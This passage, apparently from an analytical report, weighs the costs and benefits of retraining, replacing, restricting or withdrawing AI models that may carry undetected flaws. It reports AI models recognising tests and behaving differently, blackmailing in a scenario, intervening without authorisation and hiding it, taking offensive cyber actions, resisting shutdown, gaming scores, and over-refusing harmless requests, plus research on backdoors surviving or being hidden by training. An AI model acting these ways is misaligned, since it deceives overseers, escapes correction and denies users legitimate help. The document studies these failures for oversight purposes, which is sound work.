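More tests do not necessarily help, because a model that recognises one test will often recognise others like it. Suppose that six in ten flawed models would recognise every test the auditors can build. Even with unlimited testing, the odds of a flaw could fall only to six-tenths of their starting value, which leaves a chance of 3.1 percent. Kaur makes a similar argument that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.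 Measuring the detection rate on models with planted flaws does not solve the problem if those models are worse at recognising tests than the real one. The auditors would then overestimate their chance of catching a flaw in the real model.

Nobody knows how large this effect is for current systems. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. This assessment is Anthropic's audit of the model's goals and behaviour. METR thought that evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results.

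A later experiment gives some reason to think that recognizing a test does not always determine what a model does. Anthropic altered a transcript from one of the cybersecurity incidents to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is only one transcript, and the model was misbehaving openly. Auditors can more easily detect a flaw when a model behaves badly while believing it is being tested.

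Familiarity with a test can have the same effect as recognition. In a 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive at a fictional company in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) reports that several later Claude models never did so in the original test, but Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results. A model may have learned to recognise this scenario as a test without becoming less willing to coerce people elsewhere. Researchers who wrote new scenarios in 2026 found other kinds of misconduct. In one simulated research task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. The researchers picked scenarios likely to expose failures, so the figures do not describe everyday behaviour, but they suggest that new tests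 are more likely to detect flaws than famous ones.

### Where the starting probability comes from

Overseers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean audit should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw, but they need an initial estimate. They could base it on the record of earlier models, though that record provides less evidence than it seems to. If a developer has built ten comparable models and none had a flaw, the flaw rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the same statistical bound that applies to clean runs of prompts. The developer would need 59 sound models in a row to lower that bound to 5 percent.

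The developer also can't be sure that the ten were sound, only that their audits were clean. The bound is 37 percent if those audits had a detection rate of 70 percent, and 86 percent if the rate was 30 percent. Doubts about the detection rate therefore make the latest clean audit less reassuring and also raise the starting probability, which the earlier audits had seemed to keep low.

Developers supplement the record with arguments about how flaws arise. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has a claim headed "Prior expectations", based on experience with earlier models, what the training process rewards, and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The alignment assessment follows as a separate claim, in the same order as Bayes' rule, which starts with a prior and then updates it on evidence.

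The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning badly wrong goals that affect a model's behaviour widely and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It gives four grounds. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such a flaw "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, and the training the covered models actually received, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

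Of the four grounds, only the alignment assessment is an audit of the models in question, and the other three belong to the starting probability. Overseers who begin from "very unlikely" and then lower the figure because the assessment was clean would count the assessment twice. They also have to turn "very unlikely" into a number. In the worked example, they should leave the model alone if they take it to mean 1 percent but retrain the model if they take it to mean 5 percent. The four grounds also overlap, because a method that missed a flaw in the earlier models may well miss it in the new one.

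Incidents can also change the starting estimate of the chance of a flaw. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating combines the chance of a flaw with the harm it could do, so it does not translate directly into p, but it moved in the direction the rule requires after related models have misbehaved.

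Outside reviewers could supply an independent estimate if developers give them enough to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such reviewers can test whether a developer's argument is coherent but cannot look for flaws the developer missed, so their agreement should change the starting probability only a little.

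A few weeks later, METR had more access and could disagree more sharply, on a different risk. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much its models were speeding up its own research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

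Overseers who cannot defend a single initial estimate of the chance of a flaw can instead calculate how high that estimate would have to be to justify retraining after a clean audit. In the worked example, it would have to be above 9.3 percent if the audit's detection rate is 70 percent, or above 4.2 percent if the rate is 30 percent. People who disagree about whether the initial chance was 2 percent or 8 percent can therefore agree to leave the model alone after a clean result from the stronger audit, but would still disagree after one from the weaker audit.

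## Can a correction remove a flaw that nobody has identified?

In the worked example, retraining removes a flaw half the time (e) and introduces a new one in 0.5 percent of cases (g). Realistic values for both rates depend on how the correction works. Further training, such as extra safety training or fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), keeps the model, so it removes the flaw only if it changes the weights that produce it. A rollback or a fresh training run replaces the system and works only if the replacement doesn't have the flaw. Restriction and withdrawal leave the weights unchanged but reduce the harm that any flaw could do.

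Researchers have mostly tested whether further training removes flaws, using models that they made defective on purpose. They often plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can check afterwards whether the behaviour is gone, but overseers who suspect an unknown flaw cannot run such a check.

### Training a model further

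*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) gave an early, discouraging result. As summarised in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026), planted behaviour can persist through fine-tuning on good examples, training by reward, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even teach a model to better recognise the trigger for that behaviour.

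Later experiments with clean data (examples free of the flaw) gave mixed results. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, such as switching into French or printing a fixed sentence. A short run of further training on ordinary web text had no effect on the backdoors. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, studied image classifiers, which are much simpler. Fine-tuning on clean images removed the backdoor from all 11 models in one set-up but from only 1 of 8 in another, which used a different version of the network and fewer poisoned training images. Xu and colleagues do not treat the two set-ups as comparable, so the gap does not show which difference mattered. An overseer who had measured e only in the first set-up would have put it near 1, which is far too high for the second.

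In some newer defences, the defender chooses a trigger, installs a second backdoor that responds to it, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Huang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, working as an agent with software tools. The original backdoors made it delete files, leak data or transfer money.

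Installing the decoy erased the original backdoor in about 56 percent of 115 runs. In the other runs, the original backdoor survived whole, survived in part or, most often, changed so that its trigger set off the decoy's action. Training the decoy away then brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs. Success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points under the more effective of two training objectives. When a model had two to four backdoors, installing a decoy erased only about 36 percent of them, but training the decoy away still removed 19 of 21.

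Huang and colleagues also looked inside a model that behaved normally after this treatment and found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers. The treatment had stopped the harmful action without erasing everything connected with it. The experiment does not show whether later training could bring the action back.

The decoy method probably works because different backdoors rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed another when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. In one model, training away the backdoor that made it switch into German also removed the one that made it switch into French, but the backdoor that made it print a fixed sentence survived the removal of every other kind. All eight triggers were strings of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues warn that the models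 may simply have learned to ignore strings of that form.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, report that a dummy backdoor substantially weakened unknown backdoors in several model families with little loss of general ability, but their method assumes the defender knows what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. The method in *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a template from pairs of clean and backdoored models and suppresses whatever matches it. According to the paper, a clean model loses little because little in it matches the template. By the same logic, the method would have little effect on a flaw unlike the backdoors used to build the template.

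So e in these experiments depends on how closely the unseen flaw resembles one the defender can already imagine. Accidental flaws may resemble the decoys less than planted flaws do. Bouger and colleagues needed only 50 training steps to insert most of their backdoors, and none of the backdoors helped the model with anything else. A disposition that developed over months because training rewarded it could be part of how the model does useful work, and trying to remove it might damage the model or fail. These experiments are therefore better evidence about tampering than about unintended defects.

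### Failures that somebody can already measure

Further training seems to work much better when the corrector has a test for the failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten familiar problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and saw the scores on three to five tests. The agents could repeat this for up to 48 hours. An automatic check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

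The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also beat the untreated model on a further test that the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for wider trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untreated model's score on deception and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could refine their methods while the researchers submitted a single idea, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The 85 percent also measures how much a model's score improved, which is different from e, the probability that a flaw is gone.

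In a more demanding trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on simulated audits covering all ten problems. The released model, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent.

Chen and colleagues' unseen tests provide limited evidence about unknown flaws. Each measured a named problem in a new form, so the results suggest that broad training against a problem such as deception can also reduce it in situations that nobody tested, although training against a single test did not generalise. Overseers who suspect a familiar kind of failure in an unfamiliar setting therefore have some reason to expect further training to reduce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise against if the flaw is of a kind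 that nobody has thought to measure. They also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

### Flaws that earlier training has already missed

Developers give a model safety training before releasing it, so any remaining flaw is one that this training failed to remove. More training of the same kind will therefore remove flaws at a lower rate than the first round did.

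Each round of safety training can remove a smaller share of the remaining flaws than the last, because the easy flaws are mostly removed first. Suppose that a model has 100 flaws, 80 easy to remove and 20 hard, and that each round removes 90 percent of the easy flaws and 10 percent of the hard ones. The first round removes 74 flaws, leaving 8 easy and 18 hard. The second removes 9 of those 26, or about 35 percent, and the third removes about 14 percent of what is left.

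In the worked example, retraining stops being worthwhile when e falls below 0.3. The second round is barely worthwhile, and the third is not. A precautionary correction is usually a second or third round. It is more likely to work if it differs from what the developer has already done, just as a new audit is more informative if it uses new methods.

### Corrections that hide a flaw or cause one

A correction can stop a flaw from showing up in tests while leaving it in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with versions of GPT-4o that they had trained to write insecure code. Earlier work had shown that such training also makes models give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, as a developer trying to fix the problem might.

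After the full treatment, bad answers almost vanished on the standard questions. They were about ten times as common when the instructions called for a format resembling code, though they still made up only 0.41 percent of answers. The correction had greatly reduced the flaw, but a developer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that it was gone.

Another precaution made the flaw depend on the prompt instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without any precaution, the resulting models said they were Hitler in 31 percent of responses to a question about their name. The precaution was an instruction, added to the training data, that made the odd answers look like requested role-play. Seven of the ten models trained this way then claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 percent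 of responses under ordinary conditions. When the test included the same instruction, the rate was close to 100 percent.

Hidden flaws make later audits less informative. In the worked example, a retrained model has a 2.5 percent chance of an old flaw that survived and a 0.5 percent chance of a new one, or 3 percent in total. If an audit would catch 70 percent of either, a clean result lowers the total to about 0.9 percent. But if retraining has made every surviving old flaw invisible to the audit, the chance is still about 2.7 percent, three times the figure the overseers would be relying on. Training could have the same effect by making a model better at recognising tests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that did this when they worked with larger models.

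*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related worry that safety research done by AI systems could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A developer could then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Chen and colleagues did find some spurious successes when their monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, mostly because agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

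A correction can also make a flaw worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven forms of consistency training, which uses a model's own behaviour to teach it to respond similarly to related inputs. They tested 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained beforehand to have a particular flaw. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) in 80 percent of runs. Sycophancy improved in 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure to be consistent weakens erratic flaws and strengthens stable ones. Overseers who have not identified a flaw cannot tell whether it is erratic or stable.

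These models had their flaws before the correction, so the experiment shows that a correction can strengthen an existing flaw. It does not measure g, the chance that a correction introduces a new one. To measure g, researchers would have to correct many sound models and count how many became dangerous. One of Dubiński and colleagues' control groups comes close to this. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on secure code, and none showed more than a trace of the misbehaviour that insecure code produces. But with only seven models, the true rate could still be as high as 35 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In the worked example, retraining stops being worthwhile when g reaches 1.5 percent, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 200 corrected models without a new flaw. Nobody could afford to retrain that many copies of a large model.

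The table applies the removal rates from the experiments to the worked example, in which a flaw would cause $20 billion in harm and retraining costs $200 million. For each rate, it shows the probability of a flaw above which retraining is worthwhile.

| Removal rate | Where it comes from | Break-even chance if g is 0.5% | Break-even chance if g is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | Clean data, less successful set-up (Xu and colleagues) | 12% | 20% |
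| 0.36 | Decoy installed, several backdoors (Huang and colleagues) | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 0.56 | Decoy installed, one backdoor (Huang and colleagues) | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.875 | Decoy installed and removed (Huang and colleagues) | 1.7% | 2.9% |

If the chance of a flaw is 5 percent, the overseers should retrain in three of the four rows when g is 0.5 percent and in two when g is 1.5 percent. The removal rate affects the decision more than g does, and it also varies the most between experiments on similar planted flaws.

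### Replacing the system

A rollback or a fresh training run does not have to find the flaw. Its benefit depends on whether the replacement is less likely to have one. Let p′ be the chance that the replacement has an equally harmful flaw. Replacing is better when

(p − p′)·H > C

With the example's figures, p′ has to be below 4 percent.

That condition rules out training again by the same recipe when the overseers have no evidence against the model they already have. Because training is partly random, the same recipe can produce quite different models. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 percent of the time, although their training differed only in its random starting conditions. A second run might therefore avoid a flaw in the first model, but it is just as likely to introduce a new one. If 5 percent of models from this recipe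 have a flaw, the new model also has a 5 percent chance of having it, and the overseers have spent $200 million without reducing the risk. Repeating the run makes sense after the existing model fails a test, because that model is then more likely to be flawed than a new one. As a precaution, it makes sense only if the developer changes something that makes flaws less likely.

Developers can change the training data, since a retrained model may inherit the old flaw from it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with benign conversations in various proportions. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions. When asked to answer in a code-like format, it gave bad answers 25 percent of the time, and still did so 22 percent of the time when only 20 percent of the examples were insecure code. Diluting the insecure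 code reduced bad answers to standard questions far more than bad answers in the code-like format. A larger training run may not dilute bad examples enough to prevent a flaw either. Bouger and colleagues cite research in which the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew.

Rolling back to an earlier version removes a flaw only if the flaw entered after that version. Bouger and colleagues' models include a family whose language-switching backdoors date from pretraining, so returning to an earlier stage of further training would not have removed them. But people have used an earlier version for longer, so its record is better evidence than a new model's tests. An earlier version is also usually less capable, so the same flaw may do less harm. If the earlier version in the worked example were just as likely to have a flaw but could do only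 half the damage, rolling back would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, which would justify a cost of $200 million.

### Limiting what a flaw can do

For a restriction, e is the share of a flaw's expected harm that would have come through the uses that overseers close off. It depends on how well overseers guess where the harm would occur, but not on where the flaw sits in the weights or whether training can reach it. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no bad answers to standard questions, but it gave them 8.7 percent of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip. Barring the model from maritime subjects would have contained most of the problem, but an overseer who saw only its answers to standard questions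 would have had no reason to choose that restriction.

Overseers are more likely to contain an unidentified flaw if they restrict the uses that could do the most damage, rather than those where they expect the model to misbehave. A model that needs a person's approval to move money, delete records or send messages can do little harm in those ways, whatever triggers the flaw. It can still do harm through permitted uses, such as by giving bad advice that people follow.

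Withdrawal has the highest removal rate, close to 1 for future harm, as long as the developer controls every copy. Neither withdrawal nor restriction can introduce a flaw into the model, but any system people use instead may have flaws.

Suppose overseers retrain the model and also apply the restriction described earlier, which costs $50 million and prevents 30 percent of a flaw's harm. Retraining leaves a 3 percent chance of a flaw, which would now do $14 billion of harm instead of $20 billion, so the expected loss is $420 million. Adding the $250 million cost of the two corrections gives $670 million, compared with $1 billion if they leave the model alone. The net benefit is $330 million, more than the $250 million from restriction alone or the $200 million from retraining alone. The restriction would also limit the harm from a flaw that retraining had only hidden.

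## What does an unneeded correction cost the developer and its users?

The worked example has so far used a single figure, $200 million, for the cost of retraining (C). That is also the price of an unneeded correction. One possible breakdown, again with invented figures, is:

| Part of the cost | How it arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running the extra training and repeating the tests | $60 million |
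| Staff | 100 people for three months, at $600,000 a year each | $15 million |
| Delay | Releasing the model three months late | $95 million |
| Users | 30 million legitimate requests that the retrained model refuses, at $1 each | $30 million |

Only the first two parts appear in the developer's accounts as spending. The other two are larger in total and much easier to overlook.

### Training money and staff

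Estimates of what it costs to train a leading model vary widely. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, at a few tens of millions of dollars. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated about $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Replacing a model of that size with a newly trained one would cost a similar amount, while training the existing model further usually costs much less.

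When an unneeded correction discards a sound model, the developer loses what it would cost to regain the same capability. The money spent on the original training run is already gone, and keeping the model would not recover it. The cost of regaining the capability falls quickly. Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer could regain the capability of a $100 million run for about $71 million after three months, $50 million after six months and $25 million after a year.

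Developers do not necessarily spend less as a result. Amodei noted that they tend to put the savings into more capable models, so the newest model is always expensive to replace. A year-old model is much cheaper to replace, which makes precautionary correction easier to justify for older systems that people still use.

Falling computing prices also give overseers a reason to put off a correction, but usually a weak one. In the worked example, waiting another three months would cut the computing bill by about $18 million but add about $90 million to the cost of delay.

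Staff who spend three months retraining a sound model are not building its successor or designing better tests, so an unneeded correction can cost the developer more than their salaries. If they are the developer's safety specialists, flaws in its other models may go unfixed.

### Performance given up

The developer pays for retraining once, but if the correction makes the model less capable, that loss lasts for as long as people use the model. Thorstad illustrates this safety tax with a method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) devised to stop agents from resisting shutdown. They trained agents in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a board to collect coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training teaches the agent to collect as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but to be equally likely to end up in a short game or a long one.

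In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button, which gives it time to collect both coins. The retrained agent presses it only half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average. Adding more coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game can make this gap arbitrarily large.

Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score does not measure this loss. It compares each agent with the best possible play in a game of the same length, so both agents can get the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Developers could overlook a loss in the same way if they concluded that a correction did no harm because the model still passed its usual benchmarks.

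The gridworld is too simple to show how much performance a language model would lose from a correction. The decoy treatment that Huang and colleagues tested lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. If a model produces $2 billion of value a year, a correction that removes 4 percent of that value costs $80 million a year, more than the computing bill in the worked example.

### The price of a delay

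A delay can be expensive even if it wastes no training. When Anthropic postponed a pretraining run that no incident had given it reason to delay, it had no finished model to write off, so most of the cost was probably the delay itself.

*Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (Eslamimehr, 2026) gives a formula for the loss a company suffers when a court temporarily bars it from using a piece of software, often in a patent dispute. If the court later finds that the order was wrong, the company has suffered a loss from an unneeded restriction, much like a developer's loss from an unneeded correction.

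Let V be the value of launching a product now, I the cost of the launch, T the length of the delay in years and r the yearly interest rate. Let δ be the yearly rate at which the owner loses value by not having the product on the market. If launching at once was the best choice, the loss from the delay is at most

V·(1 − exp(−δT)) − I·(1 − exp(−rT))

exp is the exponential function. The first term is the value lost by launching later, and the second is the saving from paying the launch cost later.

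The $95 million in the worked example comes from this formula, using a model value of $2 billion at launch, a launch cost of $200 million, a δ of 20 percent and an r of 5 percent. The table shows the effect of a longer delay when the other three parts of C stay the same.

| Delay | Maximum loss from the delay | Total cost of retraining | Break-even chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $95 million | $200 million | 3.0% |
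| 6 months | $185 million | $290 million | 3.9% |
| 12 months | $353 million | $458 million | 5.6% |

With a 5 percent chance of a flaw, retraining stops being worthwhile when the delay reaches about ten months. Overseers who are unsure how long a correction will take should therefore treat its length as one of the main uncertainties in C.

The formula gives a maximum because the developer may learn something useful while it waits. If the model's value falls during the delay, the developer can cancel the launch, but the formula assumes it launches anyway. The delay also costs less if the developer was not ready to launch. Eslamimehr proves that the loss then arises only if the developer would have launched before the delay ended. By this result, a three-month hold on a model that needed another four months of work costs nothing.

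Eslamimehr's case studies use synthetic data, so they provide no evidence about the value of δ for an AI model. A developer would have to estimate δ from its own sales, and δ would be higher if customers were likely to move to rivals in the meantime.

The formula also leaves out users' losses. They usually value a product at more than they pay for it, and they lose that difference while they wait. If users of the model in the example stood to gain as much as the developer, a three-month delay would cost them another $95 million and raise the break-even probability from 3 to about 4 percent. A regulator should include this loss, but a developer making the decision alone has little reason to.

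### Retraining on a schedule or after a check

Many companies retrain prediction software at fixed intervals as a precaution, because the data it receives in use gradually diverge from the data it learned from. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with methods that respond to evidence.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested image classifiers on three streams of pictures, including tissue slides from different hospitals, and also ran tests on a stream of Amazon reviews. The data in each stream changed over time, and a system counted as safe while its error rate was at most 20 percent. The table gives the range of results across the four streams. Costs are in units the researchers chose, in which one retraining costs 12.

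| Method | Needless interventions, as a share of steps | Number of unsafe steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the model continuously | 79–85% | 3–6 | 52–64 |
| Retrain every 1,200 steps | 20–23% | 9–14 | 36–45 |
| Check, then act if necessary | 9–13% | 0–1 | 21–30 |
| Raise alarms only | 4–6% | 41–63 | 3–4 |

Scheduled retraining was needless on about a fifth of steps because the system was already safe. It also left the system unsafe more often than the method that checked first.

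The alarm-only method has the lowest share of needless interventions, at 4 to 6 percent, but these must be false alarms because the method never corrects anything. It also left the system unsafe for far longer than any other method. The comparison does not show that waiting for an alarm is less burdensome than scheduled retraining once the burden of responding to alarms is included.

The method that checked first combined automatic monitoring with a small number of human checks. When the monitors detected a possible change in the data, the controller sent a random sample of recent cases to people for the right answers. It used the errors in that sample to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit was above 20 percent, the system stopped answering, passed cases to people, and scheduled a rollback or retraining. Otherwise the controller made only minor adjustments. Needless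 retraining or rollback took up 1 to 2 percent of steps in the image tests, compared with 5 to 6 percent under the schedule.

The percentages are more reliable for ranking the methods than for measuring their exact performance. Retraining once every 1,200 steps cannot by itself account for unnecessary interventions on a fifth of steps, and the paper does not explain where that figure comes from.

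The results carry over only partly to language models. A doctor can supply the right answer for a tissue slide, and the fault was a rise in ordinary errors. A random sample of recent answers is much weaker evidence about a rare harm, as Kaur's figures for clean test runs showed. By Lamaakal and colleagues' formula, even bringing the limit below 20 percent takes more than 170 sampled cases without an error.

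The method is better suited to faults that develop after release and that people can recognise, such as a gradual increase in bad medical answers. A developer should check for these faults before retraining. The low rate of needless intervention in these tests does not justify waiting when no check can reveal the flaw.

### Refusing legitimate requests

An unneeded correction can harm users as well as the developer if it makes the model more cautious. The model may then refuse requests that only resemble harmful ones, such as a worried parent's question about self-harm. Researchers call this over-refusal.

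Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, gave models the same written requests with and without a blank image attached. They found that this irrelevant change can greatly increase refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how often four commercial models refused such requests.

| Model | Neutral requests: without image, with image | Borderline but harmless requests: without image, with image |
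|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2%, 2% | 12%, 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2%, 2% | 12%, 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1%, 14% | 11%, 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0%, 2% | 16%, 13% |

A developer that tested only neutral requests would have seen almost no effect in three of the four models. In two of those three, people asking about sensitive subjects were heavily affected. Telling the models to disregard the image reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 points in the three affected models. Several models with public weights did not show the effect, so not all models that accept images have it.

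Zhang and colleagues found that the blank image also lowered the share of harmful requests that the models answered, by 5 to 18 percentage points. They report this benefit separately from the false refusals, but the ranges allow a rough calculation of how much worse a harmful answer must be than a false refusal for the extra caution to be worthwhile.

For every 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless borderline ones, the image causes 23 to 51 extra false refusals in the affected models and prevents 5 to 18 harmful answers. Using the image is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false refusal in the most favourable case (23 divided by 18), or about 10 times as bad in the least favourable case (51 divided by 5).

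Harmless borderline requests are probably much more common than harmful ones in ordinary use. If there are 100 harmless borderline requests for every harmful one, the thresholds rise to about 130 and 1,000. A false refusal may waste a minute of someone's time, while a harmful answer may help someone commit a serious crime, so even a ratio of 1,000 could be acceptable for the most dangerous subjects, though it would be hard to defend for questions about privacy law.

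Models that are already safe have less to gain from extra caution. One open-weight model answered only 2 percent of harmful requests without the image, and adding the image raised its refusals of harmless borderline requests by 29 percentage points. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the image would have caused about 15 false refusals for each harmful answer it prevented, even if it had prevented all of them. A precautionary correction to a model that has already had thorough safety training is likely to have the same problem.

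Counting refusals can also understate what users lose. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) removed a pattern associated with refusal from the weights of four models. The edited models lost most of their ability to refuse, but this method leaves most other abilities intact. Another model then judged whether the original or the edited version gave the more helpful answer to harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

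Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English, and most of those languages also received weaker protection against harmful answers. In Chinese, safety improved about as much as in English, but helpfulness still fell more in most of the models. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but this was misleading because its safeguards often did not respond at all to requests in those languages.

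Refusals explained most of the difference between languages on the requests closest to the safety boundary, but little of it on the other two sets of requests. There, the safety-trained models answered, but their answers contained fewer practical steps and covered less. A developer that measured the harm from a correction only by the refusal rate in English would miss these less complete answers and much of the loss to people who use other languages.

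These results are imperfect measures of C. Yoon and colleagues chose requests that were likely to trigger safeguards, so the losses in everyday use should be smaller. Their comparison also measures the effect of a model's safety training as a whole, and one further correction might have a much smaller effect. An AI judge made the comparisons, and a model translated the test questions.

### Withdrawing a model from its users

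OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows what users can lose when a model disappears, apart from any question of safety. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu. It presented GPT-5 as a better model and wanted to simplify users' choice of model. Many users objected. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, while others missed its tone or had come to treat it as a companion. Within days, OpenAI made the model available again to paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work.

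The episode suggests that benchmark scores are a poor measure of the cost of replacing a model, since GPT-5 was supposed to be an improvement. It does not show how large the cost was, because people who complain are usually those who care most, and some of what they miss may be what overseers want to correct, such as a model's tendency to agree with users.

Companies that have built a model into their products face different costs. For withdrawn software, Eslamimehr counts the initial outage, extra failures in the backup system, lost customers, and the cost of manual workarounds and of building or buying a substitute. The losses continue until the original software returns or the substitute is ready. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone in June 2026, a customer that could switch models in a day would have lost little, while one that needed two months to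 test a replacement would have borne the loss until access returned.

A short interruption costs less per hour than a long one. If work keeps arriving during an outage and waits in a queue, doubling the length of the outage doubles both the number of delayed tasks and their average wait, so the total waiting time quadruples. Contracts can add penalties once an outage passes a certain length. Eslamimehr simulated losses for a bank, a phone operator and an airline, using synthetic data calibrated to public figures. A conventional estimate based on typical values was too low in 56 to 64 percent of the simulations.

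For the airline, the conventional estimate also favoured waiting with a degraded service, which was the worst response in the full simulation. Customers of a withdrawn AI model could make the same mistake of waiting if they expect it back soon. Overseers can reduce that cost by saying how long a withdrawal is likely to last, even if they are uncertain.

### How often corrections are unneeded

If 1 system in 100 has a flaw and overseers correct all 100, 99 of the corrections are unneeded. As with the 95 unneeded corrections in the earlier calculation, whether this is a good objection depends on how much each one harms the developer and its users.

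In the worked example, retraining would be a bad policy because the flaw rate is well below the 3 percent at which retraining breaks even. Applying the cheaper restriction to all 100 models would still be worthwhile. At $50 million each, the restrictions would cost $5 billion. They would prevent 30 percent of the $20 billion in harm from the one flawed model, or $6 billion, for a net gain to overseers of $1 billion.

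Testing first can greatly reduce the number of unneeded corrections. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems have a flaw, and a test catches 70 percent of flaws but raises a false alarm for 10 percent of sound systems. The test flags 7 flawed systems and 99 sound ones. Overseers who retrain only the flagged systems make 99 unneeded corrections, compared with 990 if they retrain every system. A flagged system has a 6.6 percent chance of having a flaw, which is above the 3 percent break-even point, so retraining it is worthwhile even though most of the alarms are false.

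### False alarms and people's willingness to act

A developer that responds to 106 alarms and finds little wrong may take the next one less seriously. This is often called alarm fatigue, and it is a harm that doesn't show up in any single correction.

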